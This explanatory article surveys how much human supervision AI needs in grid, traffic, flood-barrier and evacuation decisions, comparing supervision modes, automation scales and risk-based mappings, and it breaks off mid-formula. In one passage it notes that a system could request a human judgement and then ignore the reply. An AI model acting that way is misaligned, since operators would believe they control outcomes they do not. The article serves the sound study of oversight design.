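# How much human supervision AI needs in energy, traffic, infrastructure and disaster decisions, and why no standard settles it

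## What it means to supervise a system that watches for danger

Automated systems monitor power grids, pipelines, railways, airspace, rivers and fault lines for signs of danger. Some only raise an alarm, others recommend a response, and others carry it out. Supervision means any arrangement by which people watch, check, approve, correct or stop such a system. An operator who must press a button before the system acts is supervising it, and so is a director who set its limits two years ago and reads a quarterly report on it.

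Engineers have automated parts of this work for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) is newer, and in these settings it mostly means machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes from patterns in past data rather than from rules written by an engineer, as in older software. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes how such models can give control-room staff recommendations in real time.

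In a control room of that kind, the software might predict at two in the afternoon that one transmission line will soon carry more current than it safely can, and that protection equipment will disconnect it at about 2:40. The software might then propose opening a second line, some distance away, to steer power off the first. The operator, the person on duty who supervises the system in real time, would see the proposal on a screen.

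*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools to reach a grid control room. The tool offers operators a set of plans for preventing overloads within the next 24 hours, and the operators choose and carry out the actions themselves.

### From the sensor to the consequence

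Sensors first report the current in each line, the voltage at each substation and whether each circuit breaker (a large remote-controlled switch) is open or closed. Software then combines these readings with forecasts of demand, wind and sun, and flags any line heading past its limit. The usual measure is the ratio of a line's load to its limit. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) explains that a value close to one means the line is near its thermal limit, and that a persistent overload may disconnect it.

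Assessment means judging how likely the overload is, how soon it will come and what will happen if nobody acts. If an overloaded line disconnects, the power it was carrying moves at once to other lines. Some of those may then overload and disconnect too, so a single congested line can lead to a large blackout.

The recommendation in the running case is to switch a line out of a crowded network. This can help because electricity spreads over every path open to it, so closing one path changes the flow on all the others, and a well-chosen change takes load off the line in trouble. Han, Xu and Hill (2026) explain in *Power Grid Topology Control* why grid companies find switching attractive. The breakers already exist and can often withstand tens of thousands of operations, whereas changing the output of power stations or the demand of customers usually costs money each time. Switching also affects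 the whole network, while a change at one power station has a more local effect. For a supervisor, this wide reach is both useful and risky, because a badly chosen switch can overload a line that nobody was watching.

A grid's switches can also be set in more ways than an operator can check. A grid with 20 lines that can each be open or closed has 2 to the power of 20 possible arrangements, or just over a million, and most are useless or dangerous. Software can search many of them quickly. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) presents a demonstration assistant, built on an algorithm first developed for board games, that produced suggestions in under a second and left the final decision to the operator. An operator who approves a proposal is therefore judging only the few options the software shows, and relies on it to have discarded the rest.

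After the recommendation, a breaker opens, which is a small physical action. Almost immediately, the power flows settle into a new pattern, and the threatened line either cools or does not.

All this has to happen before a deadline. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) use the term "Last Time To Decide" for the latest moment at which an action can begin and still take effect in time. It equals the deadline minus the time the action needs. If the deadline is 2:40 and the switch takes five minutes to arrange, the operator can decide as late as 2:35. If a power station needs 25 minutes to change its output, an operator who is still deciding after 2:15 loses that option.

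A person can supervise at any point along this chain. At the sensor end, a technician can compare a suspicious reading with a second instrument. An engineer can repeat the assessment in a simulator. Mussi and colleagues describe grid engineers as traditionally working this way, exploring solutions by hand and checking each by simulation, with little automated help. The operator can reject the proposed switch, pick another, or stop the sequence while it runs. Someone outside the chain can also decide beforehand which lines the software may control.

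### The four modes, and the people behind them

Four terms describe the main arrangements. Under *human-in-the-loop* supervision, the system cannot act until a person approves, so a breaker stays closed until the operator agrees to open it. Under *human-on-the-loop* supervision, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The software opens the breaker, and the operator can stop or reverse the action. In a *human-out-of-the-loop* arrangement, the system acts within preset limits and no person has a routine part in its decisions. *Human-in-command* means that people set the system's goals, limits and conditions of use, and decide whether the organisation uses it at all. Researchers have also built numbered scales that divide automation into finer steps.

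The first two modes are easy to confuse because both let an operator reject a proposal, but they differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. If the operator is on the phone about another fault when the proposal arrives, the switch goes ahead with a human on the loop, but with a human in the loop it never happens and the line disconnects at 2:40. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) call this the crucial distinction: on-the-loop supervision allows an override, while in-the-loop supervision makes approval part of the decision.

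One control room will normally use several modes at once. The protection equipment that would disconnect the hot line at 2:40 acts without human approval, as such equipment did long before machine learning. The software that proposes the switch may need approval every time. People in the company set the limits for both. Sharma and Pursiainen treat the modes as complementary parts of a mixed system, which may need to move between them as conditions change. The mode therefore has to be identified for a particular action, such as opening this line under these conditions, and not for the grid as a whole.

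Managerial review is the set of checks made by people above the operator. These managers may never see the 2 p.m. alarm, but they authorise the system, audit its record, and change or withdraw its authority to act. In the running case, a manager might have approved the software to make proposals but not to control the breakers directly, and might revisit that decision after a year of results. Managers can also act in real time. When an incident involves several control centres, operating rules name a lead operator in advance, and Mussi and colleagues give escalation to management as one basis for that choice.

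The software company that supplies the AI system and the grid company that uses it also share the responsibility. EU law calls them the provider and the deployer. The deployer's staff know the grid, but the provider's staff know the model and, if they have other customers, may learn of a fault before this control room meets it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) addresses this gap in the deployer's knowledge. It is voluntary guidance from CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, and partner agencies in six other countries. Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes. The agencies want vendors to disclose any indication that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and they want the company running the infrastructure to control when AI features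 are on or off. The guidance also states, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety."

### Missed dangers and false alarms

A system that watches for danger can miss a real danger, which statisticians call a false negative, or raise an alarm when there is none, a false positive. If the system can also act, it can make errors of omission, where it fails to act when it should, and errors of commission, where it acts inappropriately. Errors of commission include acting on a false alarm, but also responding to a real danger in the wrong way, such as disconnecting the wrong line when a power grid is overloaded.

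A missed overload can cause a blackout, which mostly harms people outside the control room, such as patients, passengers and households without heat. False alarms do less harm each time but are far more frequent. The operator may take a healthy line out of service, leaving the grid with less in reserve, or pay a power station to change its output unnecessarily. According to CISA, alarm errors also raise the operator's mental load and distract from other work, which can lead to further human error. Enough false alarms can therefore lead an operator to miss a real danger.

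When a danger is rare, even very accurate software can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Take an invented example in which the software checks the line's outlook about every five minutes, or roughly 100,000 times a year, and a real overload is coming in 100 of those checks. If it catches 99 percent of the real overloads and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other checks, it will raise 99 true alarms and 999 false ones in a year. An operator who hears an alarm then has about a one in eleven chance that it is real. A vendor's accuracy figure alone would not reveal this problem, which is why CISA tells infrastructure owners to learn how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true ones.

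No alarm setting can eliminate both false alarms and missed dangers. If the software gives each overload a probability *p*, someone has to choose the value at which the alarm sounds. Lowering it catches more overloads but produces more false alarms. In the simplest model, where a timely alarm prevents all the harm from an overload, an alarm is worth raising when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* is the harm from a missed danger. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 percent. Alarms that only just reach that threshold will be false 99 times in 100, so an operator may think the system is broken even though the setting is correct. Choosing *F* and *M* also means deciding how much other people's blackouts matter, which is a decision for management more than for a software engineer.

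An operator who must approve each action can catch a false alarm or a badly chosen switch, because the software presents either one as a proposal. Approval doesn't help with an overload that the software fails to detect, because no proposal appears. To catch that error, somebody has to watch the grid independently of the software, using other displays or sensors.

### What changes when the software has learned from data

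An older automatic scheme might open a breaker if the current stays above 1,200 amps for ten seconds. An engineer can read that rule, test it at 1,199 and 1,201 amps, and tell the operator exactly what will trigger it. Everyone can know in advance what the rule will do, though it may be a poor rule and may do harm in circumstances its author never imagined.

A learned model typically gives the operator an estimate, such as an 80 percent chance of overload, which a single outcome cannot confirm or refute. If the line does not overload, the model may have been wrong, or this may have been the one time in five when no overload occurs. The operator can judge the model only over many cases, by checking whether events it rated at 80 percent happened about 80 percent of the time. The organisation holds the records this requires, so part of the supervision moves from the control desk to the people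 who keep and study them.

AI models are also opaque. A model may contain many thousands of numerical settings, none of which corresponds to a reason an operator could read. Mussi and colleagues point out that managers and regulators also need to understand a model, either to decide on its use or to reconstruct events after an accident. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. Tools that explain a model's output exist, but CISA considers it an open question whether they are adequate for operational technology. GridOptions instead lays out the advantages and disadvantages of several plans, so the operator can compare them even where the model's inner workings stay obscure.

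In an emergency, what matters most is how a model handles conditions unlike its training data. A model trained on ten ordinary summers may do well until a heatwave, a storm and a substation failure coincide. Sharma and Pursiainen write that a system in a new situation without adequate rules may fail to act, fall back on brittle routines, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically. A good record in normal weather is little evidence that it will avoid these failures. Accuracy can also decline gradually as new solar farms and data centres change the power flows the model learned. Engineers call this drift, and an operator who sees one shift at a time would find it hard to notice.

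Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can give different answers to the same question because their developers usually build in some randomness. CISA and its partners wrote in December 2025 that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They placed language models mainly on the business side of a utility and found predictive models, like those in the running case, closer to the equipment.

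### One overload, several ways to supervise it

Grid companies already handle overloads in more than one way. *Real-time Curative Actions for Power Systems via Online Feedback Optimization* (2022) describes a European grid code that allows a temporary overload after equipment fails if the grid company has defined the remedy beforehand. Operators have generally chosen these remedies by hand, from experience or from a library of worked cases. North American rules also allow a "Remedial Action Scheme", which corrects the problem automatically. The paper proposes a third method, a controller that would work out the remedy as events unfold and apply it continuously.

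Published advice does not settle which of them is right. Sharma and Pursiainen assign "service restoration and reconfiguration" to human-in-the-loop supervision, and the prevention of cascading electrical failures to full automation where people are physically too slow. Opening a line to relieve an overload is a reconfiguration meant to prevent a cascade. The first category seems to fit when there are forty minutes to act, and the second when there are four seconds, but Sharma and Pursiainen give no cutoff between the two. CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, which leaves open how much is too much. Leyli-abadi and colleagues state that no "one-size-fits-all" division of tasks exists and that each application needs its own. The EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems but does not prescribe one of the four modes, and the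 European standards meant to supply the detail are still drafts.

Two competent grid companies could buy the same software, face the same overload, and supervise the software differently. One might require an operator to approve every switching action, while the other lets the software act and has an operator watch. Both could give reasons for their choice, and no accepted rule would let an outsider show that either was wrong.

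## The scales that describe who decides, the person or the machine

The four modes are coarse. An operator who chooses among five switching plans and one who can only accept or refuse a single plan are both in the loop, but the first has more say in what happens to the grid. Since the 1970s, engineers have used numbered scales to mark such differences.

### From ten levels to four separate ratings

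The best-known scale came out of underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles that search the seabed and handle objects there. Nobody could yet build a robot that did such work alone, so the person and the computer had to divide it, and designers needed a way to say how. The ten levels, in the wording that became usual later, run roughly as follows:

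1. The computer gives no help. The person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
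10. It decides and acts, and ignores the person.

The line between a human in the loop and a human on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6, where the person's role changes from approving actions to vetoing them. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards, which matters because an operator can reverse a bad switch only after finding out about it.

Nearly all of the list concerns choosing and acting, and very little of it concerns how the computer or the person came to know that a choice was needed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision) and rates the automation of each separately. It keeps the ten levels for deciding and rates the other functions more loosely. For example, sensors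 that only report their readings count as low automation of information gathering, while software that filters out readings before anyone sees them counts as high.

On this scheme, the four stages of handling the overload predicted for 2:40 get quite different ratings. Information gathering is highly automated, since sensors report every line and software decides which ones to flag. Analysis is also highly automated, because the software forecasts the overload and predicts the effect of each possible switch. The decision is at level 4 if the software proposes a single switch, or at level 3 if it offers a short menu, as GridOptions does. Carrying out the decision is barely automated if the operator gives the switching command.

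Suppose the grid company now buys a forecasting tool that hides any overload it rates as unlikely. The operator still approves every switch, so the decision stays at level 4, and a company that reported only one number would still report 4. But the operator can no longer notice a danger that the tool wrongly rated as unlikely. If the company instead lets the software open the breaker once the operator has agreed, the operator still sees everything and must approve, and only the last rating rises. These two changes carry different risks, but a company that reported only one number would show the second change, which looks harmless, and miss the first.

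### Four sectors, four meanings of "Level 2"

Several sectors have their own scales. For road vehicles, the usual one is J3016, from the engineering body SAE International. Urban railways use the grades of automation in IEC 62290, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes four levels by the relationship between an AI system and its user. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published five "notional" levels in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027.

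| | Road (SAE J3016) | Urban rail (IEC 62290) | Aviation (EASA) | Nuclear (NRC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How much of the driving the vehicle does, and who takes over when it cannot continue | Which jobs in running a train belong to staff and which to equipment | How the AI system relates to its user | How far AI makes the decisions, and whether these could affect plant safety |
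| 0 | The driver drives, perhaps with warnings or brief emergency help | The driver runs the train by sight | AI supplies information but does not support a decision | No AI |
| 1 | The vehicle steers or controls its speed, but not both | The driver drives, and equipment guards against errors such as speeding | AI assists the user | AI gives guidance that would not affect plant safety or control |
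| 2 | The vehicle does both while the driver watches the road | The train runs itself between stations with a driver in the cab | AI decides automatically under human oversight | AI recommends, and a person vets the recommendation and carries it out |
| 3 | The vehicle drives in set conditions, and a person must take over on request | No driver in the cab, but an attendant on board | The user may be remote or absent | AI decides and operates under human oversight |
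| 4 | The vehicle drives in set conditions and copes with its own failures | No staff needed on board | – | AI operates without human intervention or oversight |
| 5 | The vehicle drives wherever a person could | – | – | – |

If a grid company said its switching software was "Level 2", a nuclear engineer would assume that a person must check each of the software's proposals and act on it before anything happens. An aviation engineer would assume that the software takes decisions automatically under human oversight, which is how EASA describes Level 2 systems. If the software called for a breaker to open while the operator was on the phone, the breaker would stay closed under the nuclear definition but might well open under the aviation one. The nearest nuclear equivalent of EASA's Level 2 is Level 3.

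The third level differs at least as much from one scale to another. A driver at SAE Level 3 may look away from the road until the car asks for help. At rail's third grade, the person on board is not driving and may be standing among the passengers. At nuclear Level 3, a person is supposed to be supervising. EASA's draft guidance on Level 3 allows for operations in which the user is not present.

Even the NRC's Level 0 can mislead, because the scale doesn't count rule-based automation. The NRC separates such automation from autonomy, which comes from training on data. Its example of automation is the reactor protection system, which actuates by itself when a measurement passes a limit. A plant with that system and no AI is at Level 0, but the same system would rate 7 or higher on Sheridan and Verplank's list because it acts without anyone's approval.

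The nuclear scale also mixes two measurements, the person's role and the consequences of an error. The person's role shrinks from Level 2 to Level 4, but the main change from Level 1 to Level 2 is that a wrong answer could affect plant safety, security or control. An engineer therefore has to know the consequences of an error before assigning the level, and these are not always obvious. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), gives the example of an AI system that studies a plant's turbine maintenance records to find work that staff could skip. An engineer could in good faith put this system at Level 1, but less maintenance could mean more unnecessary turbine shutdowns, each followed by a reactor shutdown, and so more strain on the equipment that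 protects the reactor.

### What "human in the loop" can conceal

An everyday label such as "human in the loop" has the opposite fault from a sector's scale, because it gives several arrangements the same name. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) separates them using the oracle machine, an idea from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute. An oracle machine is an idealised computer that can pause, send a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. In the paper, the machine is the AI system and its workflow, and the oracle is the person.

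Chiodo and colleagues' account depends on the number of "real queries", which are questions whose answers could change what the machine goes on to output. A person may also be able to stop the machine, but stopping it does not count as a different output.

In *trivial monitoring*, the software makes no real queries to the operator. It works out a switch, *g*(*x*), from the state of the grid, *x*, and the operator can only let it through or halt it. The function *g* is total, meaning that it has an output for every input without the operator's help.

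*Endpoint action* involves exactly one real query to the person, whose answer is the final output. The software turns the state of the grid, *x*, into a menu, *h*(*x*), and the operator picks from it. The result is *f*(*h*(*x*)), where *f* is the operator's judgement. This is a many-one reduction, in which the machine reduces the original problem to one question that the person can answer.

*Involved interaction* has more than one real query, and nobody fixes the number in advance. Each query can depend on the answers to earlier ones, which makes this a Turing reduction.

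The paper illustrates this with a route planner. The planner might present one route to accept or reject, or several routes marked "fastest" or "most fuel efficient". Or the driver might type "I want to visit my sibling", and the planner might ask when and with whom, then recommend the train.

A grid operator who must approve a single proposed switch is in the loop by the usual definition. Under these formal definitions, though, this is only trivial monitoring, because the operator can refuse the software's answer but cannot change it. GridOptions, which offers a menu of plans, is an endpoint action. For involved interaction, the operator would have to be able to tell the software that a repair crew is working beside the second line, get a new set of plans, rule out the expensive ones and ask again.

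"Trivial" is a mathematical description, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that a person who can only say "stop" may still perform a vital safety function. Their scheme can also put in-the-loop and on-the-loop arrangements in the same class, because an oracle answers instantly. The scheme therefore can't replace that distinction and is best used alongside it.

Chiodo and colleagues see the greatest potential for safety in involved interaction, which gives the person more chances to contribute knowledge and catch mistakes. But each extra exchange adds branches to the computation, which makes it harder to predict, and courts may find it harder to decide who was responsible for the outcome. People also have limits that the oracles of computing theory do not. In theory, a fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions is equivalent to one choice from a menu of 2 to the power of 20 (about a million) options,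 but an operator could answer the questions in a few minutes and would never finish reading the menu.

The definitions are also hard to check in practice. According to the paper, it is fairly easy to show that a person is somewhere in the loop, but much harder to show how much the system will really require of that person. A system could request only answers that it could work out itself. Worse, it could request a serious judgement and then not use the reply. An inspector watching the operator's screen could not tell these cases apart.

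An arrangement's class also does not indicate whether it works. Notre Dame cathedral in Paris had an endpoint action for fire in April 2019, although no AI was involved. An alarm reached an employee, who had to get a guard to check before anyone called the fire brigade. The message did not give the fire's exact location. The employee was on his third day in the job, and the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call. Chiodo and colleagues blame incomplete information, poor training and lack of support, among other things, and none of these would appear in a formula.

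### The case against levels

Critics make much the same complaint about the numbered scales. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) attribute many of the scales' failures to the assumption that a person is either inside or outside a single loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The scales rate who decides and who acts, but Manheim and Homewood argue that most of the difficulty lies in orienting, which means working out what situation one is in. For example, an operator who approves every switch without realising that a storm has just disabled a substation has full authority, but the approval is worth very little.

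The way a system is used can change without changing its level of automation. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety depends on having someone inside who could take over if rain blinded the sensors. If the owner starts using the car to transport children on their own, that safeguard fails, even though nobody has altered the car.

Most scales also omit timing. Level 6 on the 1978 list gives a person a limited time to veto, which could be ten minutes or half a second. Chiodo and colleagues recount that in the fatal crash of an Uber test car in March 2018, the software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before. They class this arrangement as trivial monitoring, which seems slightly too harsh because the driver could steer as well as stop, although the warning came too late for that to make much difference.

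Another objection is that the scales leave out the organisation. They describe one person and one computer at one moment, but not the manager who set the software's limits or the audit that follows a bad week. Manheim and Homewood address this by separating control from oversight, terms that laws and standards often use interchangeably. They use *control* for operational measures that take effect before or during operation and aim to prevent failures. *Oversight* takes place after the event or at the level of policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs the damage or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. They call the two together *supervision*.

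At the grid company, the approval button and a hard limit on which lines the software may switch are both controls. The annual audit of the switching record is oversight. Oversight can help prevent harm only if it leads to some control. If an auditor finds a dangerous pattern, somebody must be able to change the limits. The scale would give two companies the same level 4 rating even if one had a demanding audit and the other had none.

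The distinction is useful but less firm than it looks. Manheim and Homewood describe a factory line with a human quality inspector at the end. One could call this an automated process that a person oversees, or a single system with a human in the loop. They accept that management decides which description to use, so an outsider can't settle an argument about supervision just by asking which kind it is. They want a written record for each method of supervision instead of a label. The record would cover the risk the method addresses, when it operates, what the person does, the conditions it depends on, how it could fail and when someone will review it.

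The three nuclear regulators, CNSC, ONR and NRC, made a smaller change. They kept the idea of increasing autonomy but plotted it against a second axis, the significance of a failure. They then divided the systems whose failure could seriously affect safety or security into those whose output people have time to verify before anyone acts on it and those whose output people may not be able to verify within a reasonable time. They do not say how to quantify the risk, so the chart cannot show where acceptable risk ends.

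### Why the levels survive

Defenders of levels can answer that a scale does not have to describe everything if it predicts something useful. Parasuraman and colleagues offered theirs as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They proposed judging those decisions mainly by their effects on the people involved, including workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and loss of skills. The scale serves that purpose only if changing the level changes how people perform.

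In the experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people worked on a simulated control task at different levels of automation. When the computer took over choosing among the options, they had a lower workload and understood the situation better, though overall performance improved only slightly. When the person and the computer generated the options jointly, performance was significantly worse than when either did so alone. These results support defenders of the scales, since the division of work clearly mattered. But they count against ranking the levels in a simple order, because sharing a function was worse than giving it entirely to either side.

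Such results may not carry over to a real control room. The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to the dispute in 2018. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reported concern in the issue that research methods were falling behind the technology. David Kaber of North Carolina State University opened the issue with a critique of the assumptions behind the scales, and Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of it in their response. They wrote that models built on how an individual processes information may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that researchers should move from constrained, artificial tasks towards the problems that designers of real operating environments face.

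The scales have practical uses that do not depend on those experiments. Designers need terms for comparing options before they build anything, and *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, gives them a table of levels from high to low. Regulators need to say which systems a rule covers. EASA's 2025 proposal for guidance on trustworthy AI addresses Levels 1 and 2, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported, so a manufacturer can tell whether it applies to its system. A full account of context, timing and organisation would be more accurate, but much harder to use when defining the scope of a regulation.

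But assigning a system a level does not show how much supervision is enough. SAE presents its levels as descriptions, not requirements. The NRC wrote only that higher levels "may require greater regulatory scrutiny", and promised to work out the appropriate requirements for each. According to the NRC's own summary, its review of the existing rules, finished in October 2024, found them generally sufficient for AI, though more guidance could help in some areas. The agency's next AI plan, Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, concerns the NRC's own use of AI and contains no autonomy levels.

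## How a level of supervision is chosen

A numbered scale lists the levels of supervision but gives no reason to prefer one. That choice has to be based on the action itself: how much harm an error would do, how likely an error is, whether anyone could undo it, how unfamiliar the situation is, how much time there is to act, how busy the operator is with other tasks, and who is accountable for the outcome. Published advice varies in which of these seven criteria it uses, and in infrastructure the criteria often conflict.

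### The criteria in use

Organisations usually combine severity and likelihood into a single risk rating. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, lists factors that raise each one for AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out several steps by themselves. An error does more harm in a setting with little tolerance for error, or when the agent can change a system rather than only read it. Errors become more likely as the task grows more complex and the agent gets more freedom to choose its own steps.

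Reversibility is a major factor in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which covers government decisions about people's rights and benefits. Its four levels run from effects that are often "reversible and brief" to effects that are often "irreversible and perpetual". A system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two upper ones. On a power grid, an action can be reversible even when its effects are not. An operator can close a breaker again in moments, but cannot undo harm to a hospital patient during the outage.

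Novelty matters because a model's past error rate is a poor guide to how it will perform in new conditions. Sharma and Pursiainen want people to make the strategic choices in unexpected events, though they concede that stress, overload and bias degrade human judgement in those events.

All of these criteria tend to favour more human involvement as the stakes or the uncertainty rise, while time and workload mostly favour less. Nobody can approve an action that must happen within a tenth of a second, and IMDA warns that people who continuously approve actions develop alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept automated outputs without enough checking. But speed can also be a reason to require approval. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control of equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

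In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a Singapore firm that automates office work, decided how closely to supervise its AI agent by scoring each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. About 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, now go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30 percent, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent may not touch the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. This works partly because a difficult IT request can wait for an engineer. On a power grid, there may be no time for a person to review the most serious problems, and doing nothing may cause a blackout.

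The last criterion, who must answer for the outcome, can affect who authorises a system as well as who approves its actions. Under the Canadian directive, a department's most senior official must approve a Level III system before it operates, and the Treasury Board, a committee of government ministers, must approve a Level IV system.

### Two published mappings

The EU's AI Act requires oversight measures "commensurate" with the risk but gives no formula for choosing them. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) propose one in *AI and Human Oversight*. They rate both the AI's influence on a decision and the consequence of a wrong decision as low, medium or high. The consequence rating accounts for severity, probability and the chance of detecting the error before it does harm. Together, the two ratings give the risk level, which determines the mode of supervision. There are five levels: high (two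 highs), medium-high (a high and a medium), medium (a high and a low, or two mediums), low-medium (a medium and a low) and low (two lows).

Sharma and Pursiainen start from the task instead.

| Mode | Kandikatla and Radeljić | Sharma and Pursiainen |
|---|---|---|
| Human-out-of-the-loop | Not offered | Routine operation and instantaneous stabilisation, such as balancing load within milliseconds or stopping a cascade |
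| Human-on-the-loop | Low to medium risk | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Human-in-the-loop | Medium to medium-high risk | Restoring service, reconfiguring the network and other high-consequence decisions |
| Human-in-command | High risk: the AI only advises | Crisis management and disaster recovery: people set the limits and the AI acts within them |

The two papers use "human-in-command" for different arrangements. Sharma and Pursiainen use it in close to the usual sense. Kandikatla and Radeljić use it for the highest level of risk, where the AI may not act on its own, which amounts to a strict form of human-in-the-loop supervision.

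Kandikatla and Radeljić's scheme also places medium risk under both on-the-loop and in-the-loop supervision, so two companies could agree on every rating and still choose differently. Kandikatla and Radeljić are themselves inconsistent. They write that credit approval typically needs a human in the loop, but in a worked example they rate a bank's loan approvals as high risk and put a human in command. Sharma and Pursiainen avoid ratings, but a company still has to decide which task it is performing, and opening a line to prevent a cascade fits two of their categories.

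### Four cases

Neither paper works through all four of the cases below, so placing them takes some judgement.

| Case | Kandikatla and Radeljić | Sharma and Pursiainen | What causes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a cascading grid failure | In command: the AI only advises | Out of the loop | Time available |
| Adjusting traffic lights | On or in the loop | On the loop, or out of it for routine changes | Workload |
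| Closing a flood gate | In command: the AI only advises | In the loop | Almost none, since a person decides in both |
| Ordering an evacuation | In command: the AI only advises | In command: people set the limits | Who must answer, and when they decide |

The sharpest disagreement is over the cascade. The software's output would determine what happens and an error could black out a region, so both of Kandikatla and Radeljić's ratings are high and the AI may only advise. Sharma and Pursiainen let the machine act where people are physically too slow, provided that the design and its safeguards assure safety. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that human review can cause harmful delay in an emergency, but their matrix does not account for time. They say that even collision avoidance in a self-driving car needs human confirmation or command. Under their rule, a fast cascade would cause a blackout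 before the operator approved the switch.

A poorly timed traffic light usually does little more than lengthen a queue. If software sets the timings by itself, its high influence and the low consequence make the risk medium, which permits either human-on-the-loop or human-in-the-loop supervision. But suppose a city has 200 junctions and the software retimes each one every five minutes. A person approving every change would have to approve 2,400 an hour, or one every 1.5 seconds. That workload rules out human-in-the-loop supervision, though a company that looked only at the risk rating could choose it. Sharma and Pursiainen's mapping leads to a workable answer because they treat routine operation as a separate category, and they list cognitive load among their criteria.

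Both mappings leave the flood gate decision with a person, but the gates of the Maeslant Barrier, which protects the Rotterdam area from North Sea storm surges, close fully automatically. They do so when the forecast water level exceeds 3 metres above the national reference level near Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres near Dordrecht, according to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page from Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs the barrier. Beers and colleagues (2025) describe a layered control system in which one program determines when to close and open the barrier and sends commands to another that runs equipment such as the pumps. When the agency expects flooding, a team monitors the process and can intervene manually, which makes this human-on-the-loop supervision.

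London's flood barrier has no single water level that triggers closure. *The Thames Barrier*, a British government page, describes a mathematical matrix of river flow, tide and surge that guides the closing process, but a duty controller makes the final decision. For the Maeslant barrier, the Dutch ministry chose a computer. CGI, which built the decision software, reports that the ministry thought a computer safer because a person makes a wrong decision about once in 1,000 times. Lack of time cannot explain the choice, since the gates take up to two hours to sink into place.

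That figure is somewhat doubtful, because it comes from a vendor's account and no single error rate could cover every kind of human decision. Vrancken, Van den Berg and Dos Santos Soares (2008), in *Human factors in system reliability*, also found that the barrier's characteristics make the reliability of the whole system extremely hard to assess, and concluded that no straightforward, definitive solution exists. Still, the ministry was sensible to ask whether the person would decide better than the machine, and neither mapping answers that question. Sharma and Pursiainen include the strengths of people and AI among their criteria, but give no way to measure them.

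Both papers can lead to human-in-command for the evacuation, but they define it differently. Under Kandikatla and Radeljić's definition, an official would have to weigh the forecast and give the order. Under Sharma and Pursiainen's, officials could in principle set a river level in advance and let the system issue the order when the water reached it. Sharma and Pursiainen would probably dislike that reading, since their reason for the mode is that a crisis needs political, legal and ethical accountability beyond automated decision-making.

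### The expected-loss test

A company can also ask whether requiring approval would save more than it cost. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers a test of this kind for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The test uses how often failures occur, how likely each is to miss one or raise a false alarm, and the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones.

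The same reasoning applies to an approval button. Let *e* be the share of the software's proposed actions that are wrong, and *L* the loss from a wrong action. Without approval, the expected loss per decision is *e* × *L*. An operator who catches a share *c* of the errors saves *e* × *c* × *L*, assuming that a caught error does no harm. But the operator will also veto some share *v* of the correct actions, at a cost of *M* each, and every approval costs *D* in delay. Approval pays when

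*e* × *c* × *L* > (1 − *e*) × *v* × *M* + *D*

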